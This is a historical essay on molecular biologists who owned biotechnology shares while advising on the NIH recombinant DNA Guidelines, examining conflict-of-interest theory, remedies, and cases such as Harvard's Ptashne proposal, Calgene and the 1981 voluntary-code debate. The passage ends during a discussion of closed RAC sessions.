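# Scientists who held biotechnology shares while advising on its risks, and the parallel in AI

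## Why might it matter that a scientist who judges a risk owns shares?

In the early 1970s, molecular biologists learned to join pieces of DNA from different organisms and copy the result inside bacteria. Some of them feared that this technique, recombinant DNA, might produce a dangerous microbe. They urged the United States government to write safety rules, which it did largely on the advice of molecular biologists. From the late 1970s, many leading molecular biologists also founded, advised or owned shares in the first biotechnology companies, which relied on the same technique. Some of the people best placed to judge the risk therefore stood to make money if the government judged it to be small. The same problem has since arisen in artificial intelligence, where people who assess the dangers of AI systems may own shares in the companies that build them.

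A scientist who owns biotechnology shares may give honest advice about the technology's risks. The conflict of interest is still a concern, given what the advice was about and how little anyone could check it.

### Recombinant DNA and the rules for it

Bernard Talbot's *Development of the National Institutes of Health Guidelines for Recombinant DNA Research* (1983) describes the method. Bacteria can carry small loops of DNA, called plasmids, alongside their chromosome. A researcher takes out a plasmid, cuts it open with an enzyme, and mixes it with DNA from another species, such as a fly, a frog or a human, that has been cut with the same kind of enzyme. Some of the plasmids take up a piece of the foreign DNA. The researcher puts one of these plasmids back into a bacterium, and whenever the bacterium divides, each daughter cell receives a copy. The foreign piece is usually one gene or less,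 compared with the thousands of genes the bacterium already has. If the bacterium makes the protein that the new gene codes for, researchers can use it to produce that protein. By 1983 they had obtained insulin, growth hormone and interferon this way, which explains the commercial interest.

People feared an accident. *The NIH Recombinant DNA Guidelines* (Johnson, 1982), a briefing for Congress, gave the standard example of an inadvertent change that might enable a harmless organism to cause a highly infectious disease. Biologists already knew that work with infectious microbes and tumour viruses could harm laboratory staff. But the ethicist LeRoy Walters recalled that they had no firm basis for estimating whether recombinant DNA experiments added to the danger. He was writing in the foreword to the memoir of Donald Fredrickson, who directed the National Institutes of Health (NIH), a major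 federal funder of biomedical research, during the controversy.

Scientists themselves raised the alarm when participants at a 1973 research conference voted to write to the National Academy of Sciences about the possible hazards. The academy appointed a committee under Paul Berg of Stanford University. In a letter published in 1974, the committee asked scientists everywhere to put off certain experiments voluntarily, asked the NIH to set up an advisory committee, and called for an international meeting. About 150 people from 15 countries attended that meeting in February 1975 at the Asilomar Conference Center in California. They agreed to end the voluntary halt and let most experiments go ahead, with stricter precautions for those thought to be more hazardous, but to keep deferring some kinds.

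The NIH had created the Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee, or RAC, in October 1974. It first met the day after Asilomar and turned the conference's broad agreement into detailed rules, which Fredrickson issued in June 1976 as the NIH Guidelines. The Guidelines prohibited some experiments and required two kinds of containment for the rest. Physical containment had four levels. P1 was roughly an ordinary hospital microbiology laboratory, and P2 added safety cabinets for certain operations. In P3, air flowed inward through the whole laboratory, and in P4, scientists worked through glove ports in airtight cabinets. Biological containment meant using organisms that would survive poorly outside the laboratory. The lowest level, EK1, relied on a harmless laboratory strain of *E. coli*. For EK2 and EK3, researchers weakened the strain further, for instance by making it sensitive to sunlight or dependent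 on nutrients that are scarce in nature. Moving an experiment from P2 to P3 therefore required a different kind of laboratory, which took time and money.

The RAC advised the NIH director, who made the decisions. The committee began with 14 members, all scientists. It gained two lay members in 1976, and in 1978 the NIH enlarged it to 25 voting members, at least six of whom had to know about law, public attitudes, public health or similar matters. At first the Guidelines bound only research funded by the NIH. Other federal agencies then adopted them, but private companies remained legally free to ignore them because none of the 16 bills on the subject introduced in Congress in 1977 reached the floor of either house. According to Johnson, most of industry chose to comply. A change in the rules could still affect a company because it complied voluntarily, because it drew on research from university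 laboratories, or because Congress might yet act.

In 1976 the committee had to set precautions against a danger that no one had measured, and Fredrickson later observed that the restrictions themselves hampered the experiments that might have measured it. The NIH relaxed the Guidelines in stages from 1978, and Talbot wrote in 1983 that nobody had demonstrated an actual hazard, but the committee did not have those years of experience to draw on. Such advice depends heavily on the adviser's judgement, which rules on conflict of interest are meant to protect.

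### What a conflict of interest is

Much of medicine now describes conflicts of interest in terms that the political philosopher Dennis Thompson set out in *Understanding financial conflicts of interest* (1993), an article in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. He defined a conflict of interest as conditions in which professional judgement about a primary interest "tends to be unduly influenced by a secondary interest" (quoted in Spevick 2003, *Financial Conflicts of Interest in Biomedical Research*). The primary interest is the purpose of the professional's work, such as a patient's welfare or the validity of research. The secondary interest is typically money. The Institute of Medicine's *Conflict of Interest in Medical Research, Education, and Practice* (2009), written by a committee that included Thompson, kept the two interests but defined a conflict as circumstances that create a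 risk that a secondary interest will unduly influence a professional judgement.

For a member of the RAC, the primary interest was a sound estimate of the danger to laboratory workers and the public. Shares in a biotechnology company were one secondary interest. They were not the only one. A molecular biologist who owned nothing still wanted to get on with the experiments and to win recognition for them, and professional advancement and recognition are both on the Institute of Medicine's list of secondary interests. So the profession had a conflict before it had any companies, and shares added to it. The usual reason for writing rules about money in particular is practical. Thompson (2009), in *The Challenge of Conflict of Interest in Medicine*, denies that money corrupts more than other motives do. It is simply easier to identify, count and regulate. (One can also sell shares, which is not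 true of ambition.)

On this definition, a conflict of interest exists whether or not the money has any effect. A shareholder who votes for the strictest proposed rule, and loses money by it, still had a conflict when he voted. If the money does bias his judgement, he has also done something worse, which Thompson would class as negligence, misconduct or even bribery, and which calls for different procedures. Saying that a scientist has a conflict therefore describes his situation without accusing him of anything.

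Scientists who are asked about their shares often hear an accusation even when none is intended, and one natural reply is to point to a distinguished record and say that money would never sway them. This may well be true, but outsiders can seldom establish it, since any such decision involves many considerations, an inquiry into motives would be intrusive, and people do not always know their own motives. *Understanding financial conflicts of interest*, in a passage quoted in *Justifying conflicts of interest in medical journals*, says that the rules are based only on the premise that it is often difficult or impossible to tell whether money has swayed a researcher, and not on the premise that it sways most of them.

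The other, better reply is that people should judge the advice and ignore the adviser's finances. This is a strong argument when a competent outsider can check the advice promptly. But the people affected by a decision usually can't check it, and experts may be able to do so only after the damage is done. The early containment rules are close to the worst case, because in 1976 the experts had little to check the advice against. Still, an adviser who owned shares and thought the dangers were exaggerated may have had a conflict of interest and also been right.

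Many policies tell professionals to avoid even the appearance of a conflict. Thompson thinks this is a mistake, and so does the Institute of Medicine's committee in its chapter of definitions, which is the National Academies' *Principles for Identifying and Assessing Conflicts of Interest*. All conflicts of interest are in a sense appearances, because they are defined from the standpoint of people who cannot see the decision-maker's motives. If only the conflicts in which money influenced the decision count as "actual", the others start to look harmless. A loose notion of appearance also lets an uninformed observer cast doubt on proper conduct. This position is in some tension with both sources' view that the rules exist partly to sustain public confidence, which depends on how things look. They address the tension by counting only circumstances that past experience has shown to be risky,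 as a reasonable person with the relevant facts would interpret them.

Conflicts also vary in severity, which in both sources depends on how likely undue influence is and how much harm it could do. The likelihood depends on the value of the secondary interest, the length and closeness of the relationship, and how much discretion the adviser has. The harm depends on what is at stake, how many people the decision affects, and whether anyone independent reviews it. By these tests, a shareholder on the RAC would have had a fairly serious conflict, because members had wide discretion over rules for laboratories across the country. The committee's open meetings and the director's final say would have made the conflict less serious.

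### Why shares differ from a fee

Equity, meaning ownership of part of a company through shares or options to buy them, differs from an ordinary consulting fee in the value of the secondary interest. Suppose a scientist owns 1% of a young firm that will be worth $100 million if its product succeeds and nothing if it fails. The product has a 50% chance of success, but a proposed containment rule would slow the work and cut that chance to 40%. A colleague has no shares but has a contract with the same firm for a $10,000 fee.

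| | Expected value without the rule | Expected value with the rule | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% of the shares | $500,000 | $400,000 | −$100,000 |
| Fixed fee | $10,000 | $10,000 | none |

The loss is the scientist's share of the firm, times the firm's value if it succeeds, times the fall in the chance of success: 0.01 × $100 million × 0.10 = $100,000. Each percentage point in the firm's chance of success is worth $10,000 to the shareholder, as much as the colleague's entire fee. A rule that only delays the firm also costs the shareholder money. If the shareholder discounts future money at 10% a year, a one-year delay with no change in the odds takes about $45,000 off the $500,000.

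The example is simplified. A consultant's fee is fixed once the contract is signed, but a consultant who hopes for another contract next year still has some stake in the firm's survival and goodwill. Equity can also give an adviser a reason to favour stricter rules, since a rule that hampers a rival, or prevents an accident that would discredit the whole industry, can raise the value of the shares. Equity reliably ties the adviser's wealth to the content of the advice, whether the firm would gain from stricter or looser rules.

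Later regulation also treats shares differently from fees. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Financial Disclosure by Clinical Investigators* (1998) covers researchers who test drugs and devices for companies seeking approval from the Food and Drug Administration. It includes equity in the sponsoring company under pay that "could be higher for a favorable outcome than for an unfavorable outcome". Retainers and honoraria fall under a separate heading and count only above $25,000. Shares in a listed company count above $50,000, while a stake in an unlisted company counts at any size because it has no public price. Stanford University's *Conflicts of Interest Overview* sets a lower threshold for fees but makes a similar distinction. It treats a fee as significant above $10,000 a year, and stock in a private or start-up company as significant in any amount.

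### What can be done about it

The mildest remedy is confidential disclosure, in which the scientist reports the shares to a university or agency but not to the public. The institution can then decide whether to do more, which is why the Institute of Medicine called disclosure a "critical but limited first step". Public disclosure goes further and lets anyone who reads the advice take the shares into account. But a reader who learns that an adviser owns 1% of a firm has no obvious way to tell how much to adjust for it, and may have no other adviser to turn to. Thompson adds that disclosure can make patients more trusting when they ought to be wary, and experimenters have since examined this possibility.

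Recusal means that the scientist keeps the shares but takes no part in decisions that affect them. The Congressional Research Service's *Financial Assets and Conflict of Interest Regulation in the Executive Branch* explains that a criminal statute requires this of officials in the US executive branch. Recusal works well when the conflict affects one item on a long agenda. But on a committee that deals only with the safety of one technique, a member who owns shares in a firm that uses it might have to sit out nearly all the work.

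A scientist can instead sell the shares and keep the advisory seat. Federal officials who divest can defer tax on the gain if they reinvest the proceeds in permitted assets, according to the U.S. Office of Government Ethics' *Remedies for Financial Conflicts of Interests*. It also describes the blind trust, in which an independent trustee manages the official's holdings without disclosing new purchases. The original shares still pose a conflict until the trustee has sold them or reduced them to less than $1,000, because the official knows the trust holds them. A founder of a young private company may also have no ready buyer for the shares.

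Prohibition is the strictest remedy because it bars a person with a given interest from a given role in advance. The Institute of Medicine recommended it as the general rule for research on human participants when the researcher has a financial interest in the outcome. A prohibition can also be partial. In Thompson's example, a scientist with a patent on a drug might not be allowed to lead the trial but might still advise on the dose.

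An institution may make an exception to any of these requirements. In US government ethics, an authorised official may grant a waiver, which is permission to take part in a matter despite a financial interest in it, when that interest is not substantial. Another argument for exceptions is that the person's expertise is needed. The inventor of a new treatment may be the only person who knows how to administer it safely and, according to the National Academies chapter, may sometimes have to help design the first trial. This argument is stronger when fewer experts are without a financial stake, so how widely any of the requirements could be applied in molecular biology depended on how many of its leading scientists owned shares.

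## How did molecular biologists come to own biotechnology shares?

Chemists and engineers had worked with industry for decades before molecular biologists had much to sell. Johnson (1981), in *Biotechnology*, another briefing for Congress, suggested that biologists might only be having the growing pains that physicists and chemists had had 50 years earlier. But she also noted that biological techniques had reached the market faster. They drew on many specialities, including genetics, biochemistry, immunology and microbiology, whereas a discovery in physics or chemistry often involved only a few specialists. This made it harder to find a disinterested expert, since a company founder's colleagues in neighbouring fields might well have companies of their own.

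Universities also needed money. In the late 1960s the federal government paid for more than 70% of university research and industry for less than 3%. By about 1980 federal support was declining, enrolments were shrinking, and companies had noticed that university laboratories were a fairly cheap source of new ideas. A company could pay a professor for advice, fund work in his laboratory or license a patent from his university. A professor could also help found a company and own part of it. A law of December 1980 encouraged these arrangements by giving universities first claim on most inventions made with federal money, but the first founders had started their companies before then.

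### The founders

Herbert Boyer, a professor at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF), was a founder and part owner of Genentech, which started nearby in 1976 to make therapeutic proteins in microorganisms. In 1982 he was a director and vice president of the company while still on the university's faculty. According to UC Davis' *Nothing ventured, nothing gained*, the University of California fought Genentech in court over technology it claimed the company had improperly acquired from UCSF, and they settled in 1999.

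Genentech first sold shares to the public on 14 October 1980. The price started at $35, reached $88 within 20 minutes and fell back to $56 by the close, according to a history from Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory Press. At the close, a holding of 100,000 shares was worth $2.1 million more than at the offer price.

Early that same morning, Paul Berg learned that he had won the Nobel Prize in Chemistry, as Greely recalls in *The two months in 1980 that shaped the future of biotech* (2020). Berg had led the 1974 call to put off some experiments. He shared the prize with Walter Gilbert of Harvard, who had helped found the Swiss-based company Biogen and owned part of it.

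Gilbert stayed at Harvard for less than two more years. The faculty adopted a policy on conflicts of interest in October 1981, and the following March he announced that he would resign his tenured post. The Harvard Crimson's *Coming to Grips With Biotechnology* reported that he wanted to devote himself completely to his company, Biogen, but Johnson wrote that he was resigning rather than give up his position at the company. By then a government lawyer had cited Biogen as a reason to doubt his impartiality on safety.

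### Harvard's proposal to take 10%

Mark Ptashne worked in the same Harvard department as Gilbert and wanted to start a company called Genetics Institute. His laboratory had developed a gene-splicing technique for making interferon, an antiviral protein. Time's *Research vs. profit at Harvard* reported that sales of interferon and similar products could one day bring in millions of dollars.

Harvard's administrators became interested in the spring of 1980, when inflation was pushing up the university's costs. The Harvard Crimson's *The Ptashne Fiasco* describes the terms. Harvard would put in no money, but it would lend its name to the search for investors and license its patents on Ptashne's work to the company. In return it would receive some royalties and a minority shareholding, which Johnson gives as 10%. If the company failed, Harvard would lose only some of its reputation.

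Derek Bok, Harvard's president, consulted individual professors over the summer. On 9 October, five days before Genentech's shares went on sale, he sent the faculty a nine-page memorandum by the university's general counsel, Daniel Steiner. It discussed "technology transfer", the process of bringing university discoveries to market, and ended by listing points for and against the company. It did not name Ptashne. Many professors already knew the company was his, and the omission made some of them suspicious. Others had little idea what technology transfer meant. The dean of the faculty, whom Steiner thanked for his help with the memorandum, said he "really knew nothing about it".

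The professors objected mostly to what the company would do to the university. They worried that a professor with a business to build might neglect his academic work. The Christian Science Monitor's *No DNA deal* also reported fears that commercial considerations would make research secretive and draw students into whichever fields paid best. Harvard would own part of Ptashne's company while employing his competitors. It had not helped Gilbert with Biogen in this way, and some of the faculty resented what looked like favouritism towards Ptashne. Johnson points out that if the plan had gone ahead, people might have wondered whether Harvard was favouring its business partners each time it allocated laboratory space or promoted someone. Harvard also had no obvious way to choose if two professors proposed similar companies and it could back only one.

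Otto Solbrig, a biology professor who sat on the Faculty Council, told The Harvard Crimson that the administrators "saw dollar signs and got excited" before thinking any of this through. Bok said he had considered the deeper questions from the start, but admitted that the plan had reached him "with some momentum".

The faculty met in late October, and the discussion strengthened Bok's growing belief that Harvard and its professors would make poor business partners. On 17 November he announced that Harvard would not take the shares, citing the need to preserve academic values. But he said that the obstacles were surmountable and that Harvard could take part in commercial ventures in ways consistent with its values.

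Ptashne founded Genetics Institute that autumn anyway. He was chairman of his department when the company asked to lease laboratory space in a teaching hospital affiliated with Harvard's medical school, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Ptashne DNA Firm Requests Lab Space in Harvard Hospital*. Bok's decision had kept Harvard from owning part of the company but did not affect Ptashne's own stake.

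Few universities took shares in start-ups at the time. In GAO's *Survey on Federally Funded Research at Institutions of Higher Education*, Congress's auditors asked 155 institutions what year they had begun to allow it. Only 3.9% gave a year before 1980, while 21.3% gave a year in the 1980s and 47.7% a year in the 1990s. Eight years after it dropped the Ptashne plan, Harvard was raising $30 million to start companies that would commercialise medical research, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Harvard Has Controversial Scheme to Fund Research*.

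### Calgene and the Allied grant

Harvard stopped before it acquired a conflict. At the University of California, Davis, a dean had to deal with one that already existed.

Raymond Valentine, a plant geneticist at Davis, spoke at the Asilomar conference in 1975. He handed out seedlings whose roots carried nodules of bacteria that take nitrogen from the air and feed it to the plant, and he suggested that DNA technology might give other plants the same ability. Back at Davis he proposed a non-profit institute for what he called "molecular farming", which would have put its royalties back into research, but the university's administrators were not interested. In 1980 Norm Goldfarb, whose family firm had invested in Genentech and Apple, visited his office. On Saturday mornings Valentine taught Goldfarb genetics and Goldfarb explained finance. Within weeks Goldfarb had left his job at Intel and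 they had started a company, Calgene, with Valentine as vice president for research and development.

Meanwhile Valentine was helping to negotiate a grant to the university from the Allied Chemical Corporation. After about two years of talks, Allied agreed to provide $2.5 million over five years for nitrogen fixation research by a group that included him. Shortly afterwards Allied announced that it had bought 20% of Valentine's company, Calgene. He also had public funding in the same field, through a National Science Foundation grant.

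Charley Hess, the dean of agriculture, thought this was a real conflict of interest, because it looked as though work done on university time could pass to Calgene. He trusted Valentine, but not all the faculty did, and state and federal legislators were sure there was a conflict. A local legal-aid group had also reported several Davis professors to the state's Fair Political Practices Commission over their consulting for industry. Hess told Valentine to choose between Calgene and his role in the Allied grant. Valentine gave up the grant and resigned from the state-funded Agricultural Experiment Station, but kept his professorship and his seat on Calgene's science advisory board.

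This was closer to recusal than to divestment, since Valentine left the Allied-funded research but stayed with Calgene. It was a sensible remedy for the problem Hess had identified, the route from a university laboratory to a private firm. But it would not have addressed the concern that a man with an interest in Calgene might be asked to advise on the safety of engineered crops.

Roger Salquist, who ran Calgene from 1984, dismissed the row as "dysfunctional babble" that did the company little harm, but he was sure it had discouraged other Davis professors from starting companies. Monsanto bought Calgene in stages between 1995 and 1997 for a total of $320 million, according to news reports cited by UC Davis.

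### The case for the ties

Defenders of these arrangements had practical reasons. Turning a laboratory finding into a drug takes a great deal of capital, and the National Academies' *Academic-Industry Relationships* observes that companies will take that risk only if they expect a reasonable return. Companies also needed the scientists themselves, because the early techniques were hard to learn except by working at the bench with someone who had mastered them. A company that wanted a product therefore had good reason to offer a leading professor shares.

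Universities worried about losing staff to the new companies, which paid much higher salaries. A writer in *Science* compared the loss of professors to eating the seed corn. A professor who could hold shares and keep his post had less reason to leave, and Johnson says that Harvard's proposal was designed partly with this in mind. Letting professors hold shares would also increase the number of shareholders on the faculty.

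Critics at Davis asked whether someone who makes a discovery at public expense should then build a business on it, and whether graduate students would end up working for their supervisor's company. Blumenthal, Gluck and colleagues (1986), in *University-industry research relationships in biotechnology*, surveyed more than 1,200 faculty members at 40 major American universities. Biotechnology researchers with industrial support published more than their colleagues without it, patented more, earned more and took part in more administrative and professional activities, which is evidence against the fear that they would neglect the university. But they were also much more likely to report that their research had produced trade secrets and that commercial considerations had influenced their choice of projects. The survey could not establish that industry money caused any of these differences,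 because companies may have backed people who were already productive and commercially minded.

In a 1985 survey of almost 700 graduate students and postdoctoral researchers in fields related to biotechnology, most thought the benefits of industry support outweighed the risks, Powledge reports in *Student-Faculty Ties Examined*. Blumenthal, who ran the survey, still thought universities should regulate some relationships between students and faculty who had financial ties to industry, and possibly ban some of them.

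### How common the ties were

Nearly all the surveys measure something broader than shareholding. The table shows the main results, most of them from Blumenthal and colleagues, who surveyed companies and faculty members repeatedly from the mid-1980s.

| Year | Who answered | What the figure counts | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1984 | Biotechnology companies | Companies funding university research | Nearly half |
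| 1994 | Life-science companies | Companies with faculty as consultants | 88% |
| 1994 | Life-science companies | Companies with faculty as significant shareholders | 7% |
| 1995 | Life-science faculty at 50 universities | Research funding from industry | 28% |
| 1995 | Life-science faculty at 50 universities | Consulting in the previous three years | Nearly 60% |
| 2006 | Medical department chairs | Founder of a company | 9% |
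| 2007 | Life-science faculty at 50 universities | Any tie to industry in the previous three years | 52.8% |

*Industrial support of university research in biotechnology*, by Blumenthal, Gluck and colleagues, gives the 1984 figure. *Managing the Triple Helix in the Life Sciences*, in Issues in Science and Technology, gives the results for 1994 and 1995. The Institute of Medicine reports the survey of department chairs. The last row comes from *Participation of Academic Scientists in Relationships with Industry*, by Zinner, Bolcic-Jankovic and colleagues, which included consulting, paid speaking, research grants and seats on advisory boards, so someone who gave one paid lecture would count among the 52.8%.

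Only one row is directly about shareholding, and its 7% is a percentage of companies, not of scientists. The sample included every Fortune 500 company in agriculture, chemicals and pharmaceuticals, and a professor is unlikely to be a significant shareholder in a company of that size. The figure is therefore weak evidence of how often professors owned part of a small biotechnology firm.

Two other results come closer. In the 1995 survey, 14.3% of faculty with industry funding reported a start-up company, against 6.0% of those without. Weighted by group size, that is about 8% of life-science faculty. The Institute of Medicine also describes a study of financial disclosures at UCSF, Boyer's university. By 1999 about 8% of the principal investigators there had reported a personal financial tie to the sponsor of one of their projects, and 14% of those ties involved equity, so very roughly one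 investigator in a hundred had reported equity. But the disclosures covered only shares in companies sponsoring the investigator's own research, so an adviser on recombinant DNA could have owned a large part of another biotechnology company without being counted.

Averages across 50 universities probably also understate industry ties in the leading departments. Karen Seashore Louis and colleagues, whose work The Scientist's *Entrepreneur Briefs* summarised, found from two surveys in 1985 that life scientists were more likely to go into business where their colleagues had already done so. They named Harvard and MIT among six distinctly entrepreneurial institutions. In a 2007 survey, full professors were up to twice as likely as junior faculty to have industry ties. Darren Zinner, who led that survey, thought companies were probably seeking out productive researchers who were "opinion leaders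 in their fields", and governments look to much the same people for advice.

Even so, industry ties were never universal. Eric Campbell, the senior author of the 2007 survey, said that fewer than 65% of full professors reported any relationship with industry. He thought this refuted the common claim that the NIH and the Food and Drug Administration could not find senior scientists without such ties for their advisory panels. Medical Xpress' *Industry support of academic life science research may be dropping* (2009) quotes him as saying that the agencies "just need to look a little harder". The survey had a good response rate, 74%, and he was probably right about the life sciences as a whole in 2007. The same is less clearly true of 1980, when the government needed experts in recombinant DNA and had far fewer to choose from.

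## Did scientists with biotechnology ties help relax the recombinant DNA rules?

At least two scientists with such ties argued for relaxing the rules. In March 1981 David Baltimore, a Nobel laureate at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) who had helped form a biotechnology company, proposed with Allan Campbell that the NIH Guidelines become voluntary. Paul Berg, who had just helped found another company, wrote in support. The RAC considered the proposal for most of a year, then voted to keep the Guidelines mandatory, although by then the NIH had lifted many of the restrictions.

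It is much harder to tell whether anyone's shares affected the result. The NIH had begun relaxing the Guidelines more than two years before the proposal, and it is often unclear who owned which shares.

### Who advised, and what they owned

Commercial interests predated the NIH Guidelines. In July 1974 Herbert Boyer and Stanley Cohen, a Stanford geneticist, signed the letter asking scientists to put off certain experiments. That November Stanford applied for a patent on the basic techniques the two men had developed. *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* (Yi, 2025) describes the awkwardness this caused. Cohen said that the university had taken the initiative and that he would not gain personally. Berg worried that news of the patent would derail the discussion of safety at Asilomar. Most people at the conference had not heard of it, and Cohen refused to discuss it when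 one of his co-authors asked him about it there. In 1976 Cohen told a meeting at MIT that Stanford would require companies taking a licence to follow the Guidelines, a condition that, if imposed, might have made industry safer.

At a public hearing on the draft Guidelines that same year, Roy Curtiss, a prominent researcher in the field, told the NIH that scientists who did recombinant DNA experiments might seem to have a stake in the rules for them. He was talking about their research, not their shares, and he wanted the NIH to consult a wider range of people. Park and Thacher (1977) claimed in *Dealing With Experts* that some advisers to the panel that wrote the Guidelines had direct commercial interests in the technique. Their article appeared in the magazine of Science for the People, a group of politically radical scientists. They also quoted a RAC member, Sidney Udenfriend, who feared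 "brush fires" if communities helped to decide on biohazards. Udenfriend directed the Roche Institute of Molecular Biology, which a drug company funded, so his employer had an interest in the rules, but he did not necessarily own shares.

The table lists some of the prominent scientists in the debate and what is known of their ties.

| Scientist | Part in the safety debate | Commercial tie | Ownership |
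|---|---|---|---|
| Herbert Boyer | Signed the 1974 letter | Founded Genentech with Robert Swanson, April 1976 | Part owner |
| Stanley Cohen | Signed the 1974 letter; opposed legislation | Scientific adviser to Cetus, 1970s | Not established |
| Sidney Udenfriend | RAC member | Director of the Roche Institute by 1977 | Not established |
| Walter Gilbert | Spoke publicly on safety | Helped found Biogen, by 1980 | Part owner |
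| David Baltimore | Helped plan Asilomar; RAC member by 1981 | Took part in forming Collaborative Genetics, 1970s | Not established |
| Paul Berg | Led the 1974 call; organised Asilomar | Founding partner of DNAX, by the end of 1980 | Founder; size of stake not established |

The RAC alone had 25 voting members after its enlargement, so six names say little about how common such ties were among advisers.

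The evidence on Baltimore is thin. He had been giving the NIH his views since at least February 1976 (National Library of Medicine, *David Baltimore speaking at the February 1976 NIH Director's Advisory Committee Meeting*, 1976). According to a biography from Volastra, a company he later advised, he was involved in forming Collaborative Genetics in the 1970s. He therefore had some connection with the industry before he proposed a voluntary code, but this does not establish that he owned shares in March 1981.

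Berg became a founding partner of the biotechnology company DNAX in 1980. According to the National Library of Medicine's *Molecular Biology and a Changing Academic Landscape, 1980-present*, several companies had approached Berg and his Stanford colleague Arthur Kornberg, but the two men disliked the companies' heavily commercial focus and worried that industrial secrecy would harm research. Alejandro Zaffaroni, a biochemist who had founded a drug-delivery company, offered them something more like a research institute in DNAX, whose staff could publish freely.

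Berg (2000) recalled in *A Stanford Professor's Career in Biochemistry, Science Politics, and the Biotechnology Industry* that Zaffaroni raised about $4.5 million and that DNAX spent it all with only ten or twelve scientists working there. Its first project was to make antibodies by putting their genes into *E. coli*, the kind of work the Guidelines covered. The drug company Schering-Plough bought DNAX in 1982 for about $28 million, so each 1% of the company was worth about $280,000.

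### The government's objection to Gilbert

In 1980 the Supreme Court heard the Chakrabarty case, on whether an inventor could patent a genetically engineered microorganism. Gilbert's opinion that recombinant DNA research was safe came up in the arguments. The US Solicitor General, who represents the federal government before the court, replied that Gilbert's involvement with a biotechnology company made him "hardly an impartial observer" on biohazards, as Johnson reported in her briefing on commercialisation.

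The Solicitor General had a case to win, and his remark did not show that Gilbert was wrong, but it was a reasonable point about how much weight a court should give to an opinion it could not check. Gilbert would have had good reason to dislike the Guidelines even if he had never owned part of Biogen, because they restricted his own research. Cloning the human insulin gene required a P4 laboratory, the highest level of containment, and Yi recounts that Gilbert's side in the race to clone it ended up working with rat genes in a P4 laboratory in Britain.

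The court ruled five to four in June 1980 that such organisms could be patented. Gilbert was not on the RAC, but the Solicitor General's objection applied equally to any member who had a company.

### The proposal to make the Guidelines voluntary

By the time Baltimore and Campbell made their proposal, the NIH had already relaxed the Guidelines three times, in December 1978, January 1980 and November 1980. The January 1980 change lowered the physical containment for some experiments with *E. coli* K-12, the laboratory strain that researchers used in about 80% of recombinant DNA studies. It also let many of these researchers notify only their local safety committee, not the NIH. The November change lowered containment further.

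The Baltimore–Campbell proposal appeared in the Federal Register, the government's official journal, on 20 March 1981. It would have turned the Guidelines from rules into a recommended code of practice, with no penalties for breaking them. At the time, a scientist who broke them risked losing NIH money. The proposal would also have lowered physical containment for most experiments, though not for those the Guidelines prohibited.

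Berg wrote his letter of support on 22 April, the day before the RAC discussed the proposal. He said that the data, discussions and experience of the past six years had convinced him that his early concerns were no longer warranted. He also quoted a letter he had sent to Baltimore in July 1980, in which he called the hazard a "mythical possibility" and complained of the bureaucracy created to deal with it. He objected that the Guidelines took up the time of NIH staff, committee members and researchers, and that society had not imposed the same requirements on virus research. He would have liked to replace the RAC with something like the simple advisories that the Centers for Disease Control issued on handling dangerous microbes. He wrote that by 1981 he thought there was "more to fear from the intrusions of government" than from the experiments.

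Most of these are good arguments if the experiments were as safe as Berg believed. The comparison with virus research is particularly good, since laboratories were handling known pathogens under looser rules. But the comparison could equally have justified stricter rules for virus research.

According to LeRoy Walters's foreword to Fredrickson, some of the other organisers of Asilomar also wanted to abolish the RAC or make the Guidelines voluntary. Donald Fredrickson, still director of the NIH, and Ray Thornton, the former congressman who chaired the RAC, were willing to relax the Guidelines further but wanted to keep the committee because it could both advise scientists and reassure the public. Their disagreement with Berg was therefore more about who should make the final decisions than about how dangerous the experiments were.

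In April, instead of approving the proposal, the RAC asked for a special panel, which met in June and July under Susan Gottesman, an NIH scientist. The panel rejected voluntary Guidelines but suggested dropping the detailed rules on who should sit on local safety committees. Meanwhile, the NIH exempted research with *E. coli* K-12 and a few other organisms from the Guidelines, starting in July. Representatives of the local safety committees had asked for a change, and the RAC had voted for this exemption.

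In September Baltimore offered a compromise that combined parts of his original proposal with the panel's recommendations. The RAC amended it and sent it out for public comment. Gottesman had an alternative published three days after the RAC's version.

| Proposal | Binding on institutions with NIH money? | Other main features |
|---|---|---|
| Baltimore–Campbell, March 1981 | No | Lower containment for most experiments; prohibitions remain |
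| RAC version, 4 December 1981 | No | Warnings replace the prohibitions |
| Gottesman, 7 December 1981 | Yes | Certain experiments need prior review by the NIH or a local committee |

In February 1982 the RAC voted 17 to 3 for Gottesman's version. The acting director of the NIH accepted it, and the NIH issued the new Guidelines on 21 April.

Baltimore lost on the main point, but only after the committee had published a voluntary code under its own name for comment. The final vote is evidence that members with commercial ties did not control the RAC. It is weaker evidence that they had no influence, since the committee spent almost a year on an agenda Baltimore had helped set.

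The voluntary code was probably not worth much to a shareholder. The Guidelines did not bind private companies, so companies stood to gain from a voluntary code mainly through university research and any general loosening of what people regarded as safe practice. Suppose a founder owned 5% of DNAX, the company would be worth $28 million if it succeeded, and mandatory Guidelines cut its chance of success by one percentage point. The Guidelines would have cost him an expected $14,000 (0.05 × $28 million × 0.01). The cost could have been larger, because DNAX was short of money and a long delay might have put it out of business. But by July 1981 much of the work in *E. coli* was already exempt.

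### Did anyone declare an interest or step aside?

Apparently no one declared a financial interest or withdrew from a decision. Johnson followed the proposal from meeting to meeting and mentions no one who did, though her briefing was about the rules and she may have left such things out. Baltimore plainly did not recuse himself from the subject, since he returned in September with a new draft. Berg had no vote. He signed his letter as Willson Professor of Biochemistry and did not mention DNAX, but Zaffaroni had issued a press release about the company six weeks earlier, so a well-informed reader might have made the connection.

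In 1976 the city of Cambridge, Massachusetts, applied a stricter standard when it appointed a board of residents to consider whether Harvard should go ahead with a new P3 laboratory for recombinant DNA. Park and Thacher report that the city chose people with no personal or professional interest in the research, including a nurse, a social worker and an engineer. The first chairman, the city's acting health commissioner, gave up his vote because of a possible conflict of interest. Cambridge could more easily exclude people with an interest because its board could call experts as witnesses without giving them a vote. The NIH had made experts voting members of the RAC. In 1978 Joseph Califano, the Secretary of Health, Education, and Welfare, ordered the NIH to add more non-scientists, and Berg was among the scientists who protested. The National Library of Medicine says they feared that laymen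 would not understand the science.

Disclosure on the RAC was still the subject of a petition in 1992.

### The dispute over closed sessions

The RAC's public meetings were one safeguard, because an outsider who distrusted a member could at least listen to his reasons. Meeting in public became harder around 1980, when companies such as Genentech and Eli Lilly began to submit proposals voluntarily. Fredrickson encouraged the committee to review them until the Food and Drug Administration was ready to take over. Walters, who served three terms on the RAC, recalled that members then had to decide for the first time whether to close a meeting to protect a company's confidential information.

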